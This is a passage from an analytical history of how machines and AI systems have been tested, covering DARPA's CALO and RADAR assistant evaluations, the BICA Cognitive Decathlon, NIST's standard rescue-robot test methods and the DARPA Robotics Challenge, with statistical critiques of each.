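European armed forces took a different approach in the European Land-Robot Trial (ELROB), which the German army first hosted at Hammelburg in 2006. ELROB offered no large cash prize, and operators could drive the robots by remote control. Research groups and companies tried their robots on tasks such as reconnaissance and carrying supplies. The organisers wanted to find out what existing robots could do for soldiers, while DARPA wanted to encourage people to build robots that did not yet exist. An army planning to buy equipment soon could learn more from ELROB, because its soldiers would probably use remote control too. But the trials produced no single result as easy to understand as a vehicle crossing a desert on its own.

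### Why the format outlived the races

Stine reports that by June 2009 DARPA had no plans for another Grand Challenge and expected any future one to cover a different subject. Private companies were soon developing driverless cars for ordinary roads, so DARPA had less reason to pay for another race.

The format was easy to use for other problems. An organiser needs a task just beyond current machines, a place to attempt it and a result that outsiders can recognise as success, but does not have to define autonomy or intelligence. DARPA could also attract teams that would never have bid for a military contract, and show Congress a winner. According to its spending records, DARPA spent $57.1 million on a contest in automated computer security, $82.3 million on one in exploring underground spaces and $91.6 million on the programme that ended with a humanoid robot contest in 2015, compared with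 $21.0 million and $25.2 million on the two vehicle programmes.

DARPA also changed the format in ways that made it depend less on a single day. It planned the humanoid programme as three competitions so that teams could learn from one before the next, and it held separate underground events in tunnels, urban spaces and caves. The DARPA Triage Challenge, on assessing casualties, was still using the format in 2026. Its rulebook, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), was meant to explain the scoring objectives to teams while they were still developing their systems, whereas the desert race's qualifying event had used undisclosed weights.

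## DARPA's tests of learning assistants and human-like cognition, 2003–2008

While teams were building vehicles for its races, DARPA was paying for software that could learn from the people it worked with. The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme, which began in 2003, aimed to build an office assistant that improved with use. Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which followed in 2005, was much more ambitious and aimed to build a machine that could learn and be taught like a person. Testers in both programmes had to measure broader abilities than driving or recognising words.

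### CALO's yearly exams

PAL was a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the part called the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, or CALO. The assistant was supposed to schedule meetings, answer the phone and reply to e-mail. DARPA hoped to apply the same methods on the battlefield, so that soldiers could ask a computer for information instead of typing. Red Herring's *The invisible secretary* (2003) reported that CALO would have to pass an exam every year before DARPA let it move up a level.

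The examiners asked CALO questions about its user's work. A correct answer did not prove that CALO had learned anything, because a programmer could have entered the fact beforehand. The examiners therefore compared CALO with a version that could not learn. If the two versions score $S_L$ and $S_0$, the contribution of learning is

$$\Delta = S_L - S_0$$

and knowledge that the programmers built into both versions largely cancels out.

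PAL's researchers wanted what they called "learning in the wild". *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) defines this as learning through ordinary daily use of the program. For example, the assistant might work out that it needs the capacity of one room, ask the user, and remember the answer. Having someone copy the specifications of every building on a campus into the assistant does not count.

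The difference between the two versions' scores can be misleading on its own. An assistant that scores 0.3 with learning and 0.1 without it has gained more from learning than one that scores 0.8 and 0.7, but most people would prefer the second. A developer could also increase the difference by neglecting the version that does not learn.

PTIME, a component of CALO, managed its user's calendar. A user could type "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME would usually offer about ten possible schedules, some of which moved existing meetings. It treated the user's choice as evidence of their preferences and adjusted its later suggestions. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, recalls that the experiments simulated a period of real use in a controlled setting. He and his colleagues later came to think that CALO's evaluation had paid too little attention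 to whether the technology was useful and easy to use.

A laboratory is a particularly poor place to test a program like PTIME, because people who pick a schedule in an experiment do not have to attend the meetings. Their choices may reveal little about how they would run a real working week. But real use was hard to arrange. *Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes the difficulty of collecting enough data without a finished system that people were already using. PTIME needed to observe its users to become useful, and busy people had little reason to rely on it until then. Yorke-Smith adds that making a program robust enough for everyday use takes considerably more resources.

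Yorke-Smith also warns that testing a whole system can give a misleading picture of one component, and that testing one component can give a misleading picture of the whole system. Evans and Messina had raised this issue at the first PerMIS workshop. CALO's evaluators learned about it during the project, and Yorke-Smith's main advice is to plan the evaluation properly from the start.

A fuller account did not appear until 2016, when Berry and colleagues published *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*. Its abstract presents it as the first discussion of CALO's attempt to quantify learning. By then the project's best-known result was Siri, which SRI had spun out as a company in 2007. Siri's success is little evidence that the exams worked, because customers were judging a different product by its usefulness, which the exams had neglected.

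### RADAR and the conference crisis

PAL's other assistant, RADAR, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Steinfeld and colleagues tested it by measuring how well strangers did a difficult office job with its help. Each stood in for a conference organiser who was unable to work. The four-day conference had more than 130 talks and posters and had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. The stand-in had two hours to rearrange the schedule, change orders for catering and equipment, update the website and write a briefing for the conference chair.

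The test involved handling 107 e-mails, 42 of which were irrelevant. In one of the relevant ones, a speaker asked for Wednesday off because he had opera tickets for his wedding anniversary. English students wrote the messages and left natural mistakes in. The researchers added two imaginary academic buildings and a hotel to the Carnegie Mellon campus to reduce the advantage of people who already knew it.

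External evaluators designed a score from 0 to 1:

$$S = \tfrac{2}{3}S_{\text{schedule}} + \tfrac{1}{6}S_{\text{website}} + \tfrac{1}{6}S_{\text{briefing}}$$

The schedule score included penalties for overspending and for asking other people to give up their rooms. A panel marked the briefings without knowing which software the writer had used. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $12 for the schedule and up to $4 each for the website and the briefing, so their incentives roughly matched the score.

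The evaluators also chose the details of the crisis, within limits they had negotiated with the developers. The limits were supposed to be broad enough that nobody could train RADAR for one particular crisis, but narrow enough that its learning software would have something to do. One evaluator, Paul Cohen, had helped write the 1994 handbook on evaluating planning software. The evaluators were only partly independent, because the same DARPA manager ran both the project and its evaluation, and Cohen and other evaluators co-wrote the report with RADAR's developers.

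One group used RADAR after it had learned from junior members of the project, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Another group used RADAR without that learning, and a third used ordinary office software, mainly Outlook and Excel.

| | Ordinary software | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 34 | 32 |
| Average score | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.633 |
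| Compiled a briefing | – | 56% | 28% |
| Ease of use (1 best, 7 worst) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Usefulness (1 best, 7 worst) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The third group guarded against the trick of neglecting the version without learning, because RADAR also had to beat software that people already owned. RADAR's total advantage over that software divides into two parts:

$$0.633 - 0.507 = (0.633 - 0.534) + (0.534 - 0.507)$$

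Learning accounted for 0.099 of the gain, or nearly four fifths, and everything else the developers had built accounted for 0.027. Steinfeld and colleagues call all the differences significant, but the smaller one had a p-value of nearly 0.088, above the usual threshold of 0.05. RADAR without learning may have been no better than Outlook and Excel, and people found it harder to use and less useful.

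### What the RADAR result can support

The comparison between the two versions of RADAR is more reliable than the comparison with ordinary software. Both RADAR groups took the test in the spring of 2006, whereas the people with ordinary software had taken it the previous autumn, and a different team had scored them. The effect of learning was also large and statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

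That figure probably overstates the certainty of the result, because an ordinary t-test treats each person's score as independent. Everyone in a session used the same software, and a software fault or a poor explanation could affect the whole session. A session could have 15 people, so the 32 people who used RADAR with learning may have attended only three or four sessions. The researchers spread the sessions over the week and the day and found no apparent bias from starting times. The Army had a similar problem when each of its vehicles spent half a day on one course.

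They also excluded some people after the test. Many of the reasons were sensible, such as falling asleep or an undetected software fault. But in doubtful cases, such as a participant with weak English, the external evaluator looked at the person's results before deciding whether to exclude that person. Deciding without seeing the results would have been safer.

People with the learning version were half as likely to compile a briefing, and as a group they scored worse on that part of the test. Steinfeld and colleagues suspect that this had more to do with how people chose to divide their time than with a fault in the software. The total score still favoured the learning version because the schedule counted four times as much as the briefing. If the conference chair had cared mainly about the briefing, the learning version might have looked worse than the version without learning.

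The test could not show which parts of RADAR had helped. Five of its components learned through use, and these could be switched on and off in 32 combinations. Testing each combination with 30 people would require 960 people, which the researchers called unrealistic. They could link the gain in publishing the schedule to one component, which learned how to update many web pages at once, but several components had contributed to the better schedules.

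The researchers were pleased they had scored the person and the software together, because it let them measure improvements from components invented after they designed the test. About 30 people in each group had been enough to detect the effect of learning, and the sessions exposed many unknown bugs. DARPA wanted the test to stay the same every year, which the researchers thought nearly impossible for such a complicated test. They planned to include a group with ordinary software each time, as a baseline for small changes in difficulty. They also hoped that by the fourth year a person with RADAR would beat a person with a human assistant.

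RADAR's result is good evidence that software which had learned about a conference helped people reorganise it, but much weaker evidence of general learning ability. The junior staff who trained RADAR worked in the same imaginary world as the people who took the test, so part of the benefit may have come simply from RADAR having collected facts about its rooms. A test of broader learning would have moved RADAR to a hospital or a warehouse and measured how quickly it became useful there.

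### A decathlon for a machine toddler

DARPA also wanted a contest in cognition to rival its vehicle races. Simpson and Twardy recount in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, a paper for the 2008 PerMIS workshop, that the agency held a planning meeting in January 2005. It had asked MITRE, a non-profit research company, to explain why earlier proposals had failed. MITRE concluded that a good challenge would be simple to measure, exciting to the public, and hard to win with tricks or brute computing power. It would also show which abilities a machine lacked. These requirements are difficult to combine. A desert race, for example, is exciting and simple to measure, but the distance a vehicle covers does not show which of its abilities failed.

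In August 2007, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* reported that eight teams had finished the first phase of the BICA programme, in which they drew up plans for machines based on findings about the brain and human psychology. Shane Mueller, who worked for a research company in Ohio, helped design the tests for these machines. In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, Mueller explains why he and his colleagues did not use Alan Turing's test in its usual form, a conversation in which the machine tries to pass for a person.

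Mueller objected that almost no leading researcher was trying to pass the Turing test. Much of the field now worked on vision, movement and robotics, which a conversation does not test, and the main Turing test competition had become a contest for chatbots. Programs could also use tricks to pass a test that was only verbal. Passing without tricks was far beyond the machines of 2008, so the test could not guide a five-year programme.

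Mueller kept Turing's idea of comparing machines with people but split it into three choices: what the machine has to do, whom it has to match and how closely. He wanted the machine to act in a physical or simulated world, which is harder than only talking. To compensate, he chose an easier person to match, a typical two-year-old.

The Cognitive Decathlon had 23 tests in six groups.

| Group | Tests | Example |
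|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4 | Decide whether two objects are the same when one has been turned |
| Search and navigation | 5 | Visit every target light in a room by a short route |
| Manual control and learning | 5 | Watch a device do a job, infer the goal and achieve it |
| Knowledge | 2 | Say whether a group of objects has appeared in this room before |
| Language and concepts | 5 | Learn a new noun, adjective or verb from examples |
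| Simple movement | 2 | Follow a moving object with the eyes |

Mueller also planned longer "challenge scenarios" that required many abilities together, and he planned to assess how closely each machine's workings resembled those of a brain. He wanted one flexible system to take all the tests, so that teams would not build a separate program for each. Unlike the PerMIS organisers' vector of intelligence, the decathlon included procedures that a tester could carry out.

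### How close to a person

Mueller distinguished several degrees of likeness. A machine shows *competence* if it does at least as well as the person it has to match. It shows *resemblance* if it also reproduces the main patterns in human performance, including typical errors. *Verisimilitude* is stricter and requires that nobody be able to pick out the machine's results from a set of human ones. The strictest standard requires the machine to reproduce the whole spread of results from a group of people.

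The BICA tests would first measure how well systems performed tasks, and later also how closely they resembled humans. Mueller expected to use published experiments on adults and children for most of the human comparisons, with new experiments where necessary.

The test with the target lights is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of points. According to Mueller, people usually find a route about 5 percent longer than the shortest one, and their thinking time grows in proportion to the number of points. A program that checks every possible route would find the shortest one but would soon become impossibly slow as points were added. Mueller took this as a sign that people solve the problem differently, probably by relying on their visual system. But a good result would not prove that a machine worked the way people do,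 because programs that start with a rough route and repeatedly improve it can also get close to the shortest one quickly.

Reaching for an object shows how competence and resemblance can conflict. Under Fitts's law, the time a person takes to reach a target depends on the distance $D$ and the target's width $W$ roughly as

$$T = a + b\log_2\frac{D}{W}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Doubling the distance therefore adds the same fixed time, $b$, whether the target was near or far. A robot arm that moves at a steady speed takes twice as long to go twice as far. It could be faster than a person at every distance and still fail to resemble one.

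Mueller acknowledged the objection that beating people might be a sign of intelligence, but he pointed to uses in which human weaknesses matter. A simulated enemy in a training exercise should make the mistakes a real one would make, and a program that predicts how people will behave should reproduce their mistakes too. Human-like errors could also be evidence that a machine was organised like a brain, which was BICA's purpose. They matter much less to someone who only wants to know what a machine can do, such as a buyer of robot arms.

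### The gaps that Simpson and Twardy found

Simpson and Twardy liked the idea of a decathlon but thought its designers should have started from a modern theory of human intelligence. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has ten broad abilities. Psychologists derived the model by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together among people. Measuring an ability properly requires at least two different tests of it, each depending as little as possible on other abilities.

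They labelled each decathlon test with the abilities they thought it used. Counting their labels gives this result:

| Ability | Decathlon tests that use it |
|---|---|
| Visual processing | 14 |
| Long-term memory | 11 |
| Short-term memory | 8, including 2 uncertain |
| Acquired knowledge | 5 |
| Processing speed | 4 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 2 |
| Reading and writing | 0 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0 |
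| Reaction time | 0 |
| Hearing | All, if the tester speaks the instructions |

Simpson and Twardy wanted more tests of reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, reaction time, processing speed and reasoning. Some existing tests covered processing speed and reasoning, but always mixed with other abilities. In one test, a target light is more likely to be in some places than others, and the machine has to learn where to look. Simpson and Twardy labeled this test as using vision, speed, reasoning and both kinds of memory, so a machine that failed it could be weak in any of the five.

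Their criticism would be decisive against a test of adult intelligence but is weaker against one based on a toddler. Two of the gaps exist because two-year-olds cannot read, write or do arithmetic. Mueller also intended to compare the speed of a machine's eye and hand movements with people's, though Simpson and Twardy left those tests out of their model. The lack of reasoning tests is more serious, because BICA was supposed to produce machines that could cope with new situations.

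To fill the gaps, Simpson and Twardy suggested borrowing from a computerised set of tests that the company NTI had developed to assess people for particular jobs. In one, a person sees a male and a female figure on either side of a vehicle and must say which is on the vehicle's right, even when the vehicle is upside down. Simpson and Twardy proposed shortening the time limit until the person or machine got half the answers wrong, and using that limit as the score. This would score people and machines on the same scale, but a faster computer could improve a machine's score without any change to its software.

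### Cancellation and the version for people

Route Fifty reported in August 2007 that DARPA was seeking proposals for BICA's second phase, in which teams would build and test their machines. By the time Mueller wrote his paper for an April 2008 conference, DARPA had decided not to fund the later phases, and nobody had used the decathlon. In a blog post titled *The Cognitive Decathlon*, Mueller (2010) calls the cancellation sad and "perhaps inevitable", but neither the post nor the paper gives a reason. Possible reasons are the ambitious five-year schedule and the lack of an immediate military use for a machine with a toddler's range of abilities, but these are guesses.

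Mueller later put many of the tests, which were intended to judge machines, into PEBL, a program for running psychology experiments. For this version, according to the abstract of *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*, he concentrated on tasks that people perform differently from common AI methods. He thought the differences could reveal how the human mind is organised.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

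Psychologists can infer a broad ability from a short test because they have checked the connection in large numbers of people. Someone who can remember a long string of digits will, on average, also do somewhat better at other mental tasks. A computer can store a billion digits and be unable to do anything else, so its memory for digits is not evidence of a broader ability.

Simpson and Twardy cite a program of only 960 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. It reached average human scores on several IQ tests, mostly by answering questions on arithmetic, logic and patterns. It did badly on three others, scoring 59, 60 and 84, and Sanghi and Dowe did not try it on the two standard tests that clinicians use, which rely heavily on language. Simpson and Twardy concluded that those particular tests were flawed and that a broader battery could avoid the problem.

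A broader battery would have stopped that program, but a team could still have written 23 small programs, one for each test. Simpson and Twardy saw the same weakness in NTI's collection. They suggested switching between tasks without warning, and possibly barring some kinds of program. In one memory test, for example, the person has to compare each number with one that appeared several steps earlier, which is tiring for people but trivial for a program that keeps a list. A tester who bars such programs is no longer judging only by behaviour.

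Human tests can also be unfair to machines. Simpson and Twardy thought that understanding the instructions might often be harder than doing the task. The final report of George Mason University's BICA team, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (De Jong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008), raised the concern that poor vision, language or movement would hide a machine's real thinking ability, and proposed tests that needed little of these. In one, a player has to leave a maze before a guard reaches the exit. In some rounds, the guard is secretly the player's own reflection, which copies every move. It cannot be tricked, but it also cannot block the exit. Most of the students who tried the test learned to tell the reflection from a real guard within 10 to 20 rounds.

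This test is ingenious and has a human baseline, but it suited its inventors, whose own design centred on a model of the self. They also wanted to look inside each machine to check that it had used memories of its own experience and had not simply stored the answers. This would help a tester interpret a pass if the tester and the machine's designers agreed on what such a memory looks like in software.

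De Jong and colleagues suggested combining the results as psychologists do when they calculate *g*, a measure of general intelligence. If $z_{ij}$ is machine $i$'s score on test $j$, adjusted so that all tests have the same average and spread, its overall score is

$$g_i = \sum_j a_j z_{ij}$$

The method sets the weights $a_j$, whose squares add up to 1, to make the overall scores vary as much as possible. Among thousands of people, the weights are fairly stable because most mental abilities tend to correlate. If BICA's eight first-phase teams had each built a machine, the tester would have had only eight sets of scores on 23 tests, and adding or removing one machine could have changed the weights considerably. A tester who used the weights from people instead would be assuming that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people, which is what the tester would need to find out.

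The assumption that a visual search score measures a general ability in machines can be tested by checking whether machines that score well also do well on new search tasks their builders have not seen. Some human patterns of performance may depend more on training than on having a brain. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, and Simpson and Twardy note that a simple neural network made similar errors if it had practised reading words more than naming colours. Researchers would have needed scores from many different machines on the same battery to find out how far such similarities go, but DARPA cancelled BICA before the decathlon produced any scores.

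## Standard tests for rescue robots and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

From 2000, NIST's engineers worked on a much narrower question than the Cognitive Decathlon's: whether a robot could search a collapsed building.

### From a mock ruin to written standards

In July 2000 NIST announced a portable test course that imitated a collapsed building. NIST engineers took the course to Austin, Texas, for the first competition between search-and-rescue robots. They planned to install it or a copy in Melbourne a month later for RoboCup, an international robot championship.

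Jacoff, Messina and Evans presented the course at the first PerMIS workshop in August 2000, in *A Standard Test Course for Urban Search and Rescue Robots*. They acknowledged that it was difficult to separate a robot's mind from its body and to score a robot that worked closely with a person.

A year later, Tom Haus, a Los Angeles firefighter, watched robots fail to cross the rubble of the World Trade Center. "They didn't have the mobility to go where we needed to go," he recalls in *Adam Jacoff*, a Service to America Medals profile of the NIST engineer who led the work. Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security had seen people arrive at disasters with robots that emergency workers did not know how to use. In 2005 his department began paying NIST to develop a full set of tests.

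NIST first asked federal search-and-rescue teams what they needed, and they supplied more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot, according to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*. Engineers built rough test apparatus for the most important requirements and tried it at robot competitions, each of which gave them more than 100 runs by robots of many designs. They then took the apparatus to training sites, where emergency workers could judge whether it resembled their work. One such exercise in Texas involved about 35 robots, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders, Developers Put Rescue Robots to the Test* (2008).

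The last step was a ballot at ASTM International, a private standards organisation, whose robot committee gave equal representation to developers, emergency workers and people who run tests. Procedures the committee approved became standard test methods, which were written down and specified the apparatus so that anyone could repeat them. They did not specify the robot, which could have wheels, tracks or legs. SDM's *Proposed ASTM Intl. Test Methods for Robots Will Support Bomb Squads* reported in September 2016 that the committee had 15 such methods and was working to double the number.

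### Testing a robot on stairs

The stair test shows how the methods work. The apparatus is a flight of stairs between two walls, with a landing at each end. The tester chooses the slope, which can be as steep as 45 degrees, and whether the treads are wood or steel, wet or dry. The stairs are at least 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres wide, depending on where the robot will work rather than on its size, so a robot meant to board aircraft should use the narrowest. Extra walls can make the landings square, which forces the robot to turn on the spot as it would in a stairwell. A safety rope keeps the robot from falling.

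The robot's developer supplies an expert operator so that the score reflects the best the robot can do. The operator may practise beforehand while watching the robot, but during the test must sit out of sight and earshot of the stairs and rely on the robot's cameras and other sensors. The operator drives the robot over the stairs 10 to 30 times.

If the robot gets stuck, the operator can go to it, put it back at the start and spend up to ten minutes on repairs. Repairs may use only the tools that normally travel with the robot, and no spare parts beyond things like tape and cable ties. The tester records each success and the time and cause of each fault, along with the temperature, humidity, lighting and radio settings. Four synchronised videos show the robot from two angles, the operator's screen and the operator's hands.

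NIST prints a form for a fictional robot on 45-degree stairs. It lost a track on the 7th repetition, flipped over on the 13th and lost its camera on the 28th. A pause to replace the safety rope did not count against it. The robot completed 27 of 30 repetitions in 15 minutes, or 1.8 a minute. (The last fault is marked at 42 minutes, so nobody should read much into the fictional speed.)

### What 30 repetitions can prove

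A robot passes with no faults in 10 repetitions, one in 20 or three in 30. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi describe this as roughly 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. To check the claim, suppose that a robot really completes only 80 percent of its repetitions, and that one fault does not make another more likely. Its chance of having three faults or fewer in 30 is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{30}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{30-k} \approx 0.123$$

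A robot that is exactly 80 percent reliable would therefore fail this test about 88 percent of the time, and a less reliable one would fail more often. The fictional robot succeeded in 90 percent of its 30 repetitions, but this supports only the claim that it is at least 80 percent reliable, with 88 percent confidence.

The actual rule is a little more generous, because the tester checks after 10 repetitions, then after 20 and then after 30, so the robot has three chances to pass. The same borderline robot has a 10.7 percent chance of passing at the first check, a 2.9 percent chance of failing that and passing at the second, and a 5.9 percent chance of passing only at the third:

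$$0.107 + 0.029 + 0.059 = 0.195$$

The confidence is therefore 80.5 percent, almost exactly what Jacoff and his colleagues state.

The calculation assumes a single attempt, but developers can try a test as often as they like. Every attempt after the first must include 30 repetitions, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but the borderline robot would still have a 38 percent chance of passing at least one of three attempts. Developers can also withhold a bad result, which NIST allows so that they will try difficult tests without fear of embarrassment. NIST marks both withheld results and tests the robot never took as "abstained", and advises buyers to treat an abstention in any essential test as a failure. Buyers who follow that advice are fairly well protected against missing results, but they should still ask how many attempts a pass required, since NIST's form records the attempt number.

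### From test results to purchases

Bomb squads around Washington were among the first buyers to use the tests. In 2007 they held a competition based on an early version and together spent $1 million on robots of two models, one large and one small, according to Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Since they all bought the same models, neighbouring squads could operate one another's robots.

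A larger purchase followed in 2011, when the Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs wanted light robots that soldiers could throw into buildings. It chose 27 test methods. NIST added a new one in which someone threw the robot over a 2.4-metre wall. The operator then had to drive it around a circle, read labels on a barrel and listen for spoken numbers. The developers were reluctant to throw their machines at first, but some then redesigned the wheels or changed materials. The office initially spent about $32 million on robots for field testing in Afghanistan.

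NIST tells buyers to choose 20 to 30 tests, decide which five or ten matter most, and set pass marks that robots have already reached. It advises against starting with a list of everything they want, because the requirements often conflict and no robot can meet them all. When the robots arrive, the manufacturer's expert repeats the tests, and the robots should achieve at least 80 percent of the original results.

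By 2024, NIST estimated that buyers had used these tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for work on improvised bombs, and more than $70 million worth including firefighters' robots. These sums show that buyers trusted the results, but not how much better the robots were than those they would have chosen without the tests. NIST believes that the throwable robots would "almost certainly" have failed in the field without the redesigns, but that is its judgement of its own programme.

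### Separate tasks, and a separate score for the operator

A robot that completes the whole process gets 20 to 30 results but no overall score. NIST refuses to combine the results because a change that improves one can worsen another. Adding an arm, for example, may make a robot worse at climbing stairs. The sponsor receives charts that compare all the robots by name, while each developer can identify only its own.

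None of the tests measures intelligence. If a robot's software helps it stay centred in a corridor or turn itself upright, the benefit appears only as faster or more reliable performance. Testers also record the percentage of time that the operator is controlling the robot, as a rough measure of workload. NIST expected to use its ALFUS scale to define levels of autonomy for these tests, but emergency workers' robots have had little autonomy to grade. Competition robots had been mapping mazes with lasers for years when Jacoff and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet put this ability into service.

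The operator is scored separately from the robot. Jacoff (2022), in *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods*, writes that mission success equals the robot's capabilities plus the operator's proficiency. The developer's expert operator counts as 100 percent proficient, so if the expert completes two tasks a minute, a bomb technician who completes one scores 50 percent. More than 200 technicians practised this way at four exercises in 2015.

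This is a sensible way to find out whether a bomb squad needs more training or a better robot. It does not completely separate the machine from the person, because the robot's score always includes the expert's skill. A manufacturer with an exceptional driver could make a mediocre robot look good, and ordinary users would then appear bad at driving it.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA took the opposite approach and combined many tasks into one score. It launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012, a year after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, where people could not safely do urgent work inside the damaged plant. DARPA already sponsored NIST's test methods, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, and NIST helped design the contest's tests. Both the contest and NIST's test methods include doors, stairs and uneven ground.

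The DARPA Robotics Challenge trials took place at a Florida speedway in December 2013 with 16 robots, according to Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*. Teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots between tasks. The robots had external power and constant communication with their operators. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that only three teams scored more than half the available points.

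The finals, in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015, were much harder. A robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole with a drill, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb some stairs. It had an hour for all eight tasks and had to carry its own power. Each task was worth one point, and the faster team won ties. Each team had one run per day, and its better run counted.

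DARPA also restricted communications, as a disaster might. One link was always available, but it carried only about 9,600 bits a second, so a one-megabyte photograph would take 14 minutes to arrive. Operators had a much faster connection only in some places or at some moments, which gave an advantage to robots that could work without constant instructions.

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals. Team KAIST of South Korea won the $2 million first prize when its robot, DRC-Hubo, completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC Robotics of Florida also completed all eight but took about six minutes longer. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, with a robot called CHIMP, came third, about five minutes behind IHMC. The German team NimbRo finished in 34 minutes but came fourth because it scored only seven points. Ten teams scored more than half the points, compared with three in the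 trials, although the finals were harder.

The public mostly remembered the falls. A compilation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as DARPA's own compilation. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) complained that only a few robots had got through the course on their feet. The official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), says the programme's purpose was to "develop and demonstrate" technology for disasters. By that standard, the successes mattered more than the failures, as in the desert races.

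### What a point concealed

A point showed that a team had completed a task once, with some mixture of human and automatic control. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, tried to determine the mixture by collecting reports from the teams and watching the videos. They found that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous, even within one task. Typically, a person marked the valve or door handle in a picture and, if all went well, did little else. The software then often refined the marked position, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced.

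Teams divided the work between operators and robots differently. The Robot Report describes IHMC's operator taking over when the robot seemed stuck, while NimbRo had nine people controlling its robot during different tasks, one of them wearing a virtual-reality headset. Both teams earned the same point for opening a door, so the score did not reflect how many operators a robot needed, which would have mattered to a fire chief with only one to spare.

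Operators also caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams made at least one serious operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task, even though the operators had practised for months. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that research on better ways for people to control robots would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) also found an association between the teams' performance and how their operators and robots worked together. The association was across a small number of teams, so it cannot show how any one team would have done with another's controls.

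The tie-breaker probably made the errors worse. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, and CHIMP fell. The WPI-CMU team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, ignored speed and finished one run with about 30 seconds left, and its two-legged robot never fell. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast; hurrying caused trouble because it led operators to make mistakes.

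The points also didn't show how often someone had to rescue a robot. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson and colleagues thought that, of the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, if nobody could have reached the robots on either day. That excludes the winner and the runner-up. Atkeson and most of his co-authors belonged to WPI-CMU, so they had a reason to prefer a measure on which their team did well. But whether a robot can manage without rescue is a reasonable measure for one meant to go where people cannot.

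Luck with communications also mattered. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost its connection for at least six minutes where it should have had full communications, and the clock kept running. The team admits that it could have programmed the robot to continue on its own. CHIMP lost its connection while driving and crashed the car.

A score of eight also says little about reliability. If a robot has an 80 percent chance of completing each task, its chance of completing all eight in one run is

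$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

With two runs, the robot has about a 31 percent chance of at least one perfect score. Under NIST's rules, it would fail most of the individual tests. But the contest showed whether a robot could go from one task to the next without overheating, running out of power or getting stuck, which the individual tests could miss.

Most teams had also prepared for these particular tasks by building copies of the course. Their software usually had just one plan for each job, so small differences could cause problems. KAIST's robot had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and a Japanese robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. Practising a known test is legitimate, and NIST encourages it too. But these failures are good evidence that a robot's point for drilling measured its skill with that drill and that wall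 more than any general ability to use tools.

### After the contest

DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, said "This is the end of the DARPA Robotics Challenge" when the agency announced the results, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Three Teams Take Top Honors at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2015). Atkeson and colleagues expected the robots' performance to improve dramatically if DARPA held further rounds, but the agency moved on to other subjects.

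The number of standard tests has continued to grow, and in 2024 NIST counted more than 50 methods for robots on land, in the air and in water. The National Fire Protection Association has made some of the small-drone tests job requirements in its standard for public-safety drones, so fire departments can use them to check pilots as well as aircraft. A buyer can still repeat an old test on a new robot and compare the results if the apparatus and settings are the same.

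The competitions have also continued, and twenty-three teams took part in RoboCup Rescue in Incheon, South Korea, in 2026. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, report that many of the competition's ten test lanes, which include gravel, stairs, doors and a maze, derive from the ASTM methods. They also report that Adam Jacoff of NIST chairs the ASTM committee responsible for those methods. This is good evidence that researchers still use the tests, but it doesn't show how often buyers now use them to choose robots.

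RoboCup's organisers are also returning to the problem of mind and body that Jacoff, Messina and Evans raised in 2000. Teams have traditionally brought their own robots, but in a new competition, still under development, every team will use the same model, as in LAGR. The robot is a commercial four-legged machine with wheels for feet. Teams will have to publish their software afterwards. Remote control will still earn points, but fewer than autonomous work, and Wang and colleagues want the two kinds of result reported separately.

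## What today's AI safety institutes inherit and repeat

NIST's robotics engineers test machines that a fire department might buy. A newer part of the agency tests large language models, largely to find out whether they could help someone break into computers or make a weapon. This newer group is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute and has been renamed twice in about three years.

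### The two institutes in late 2026

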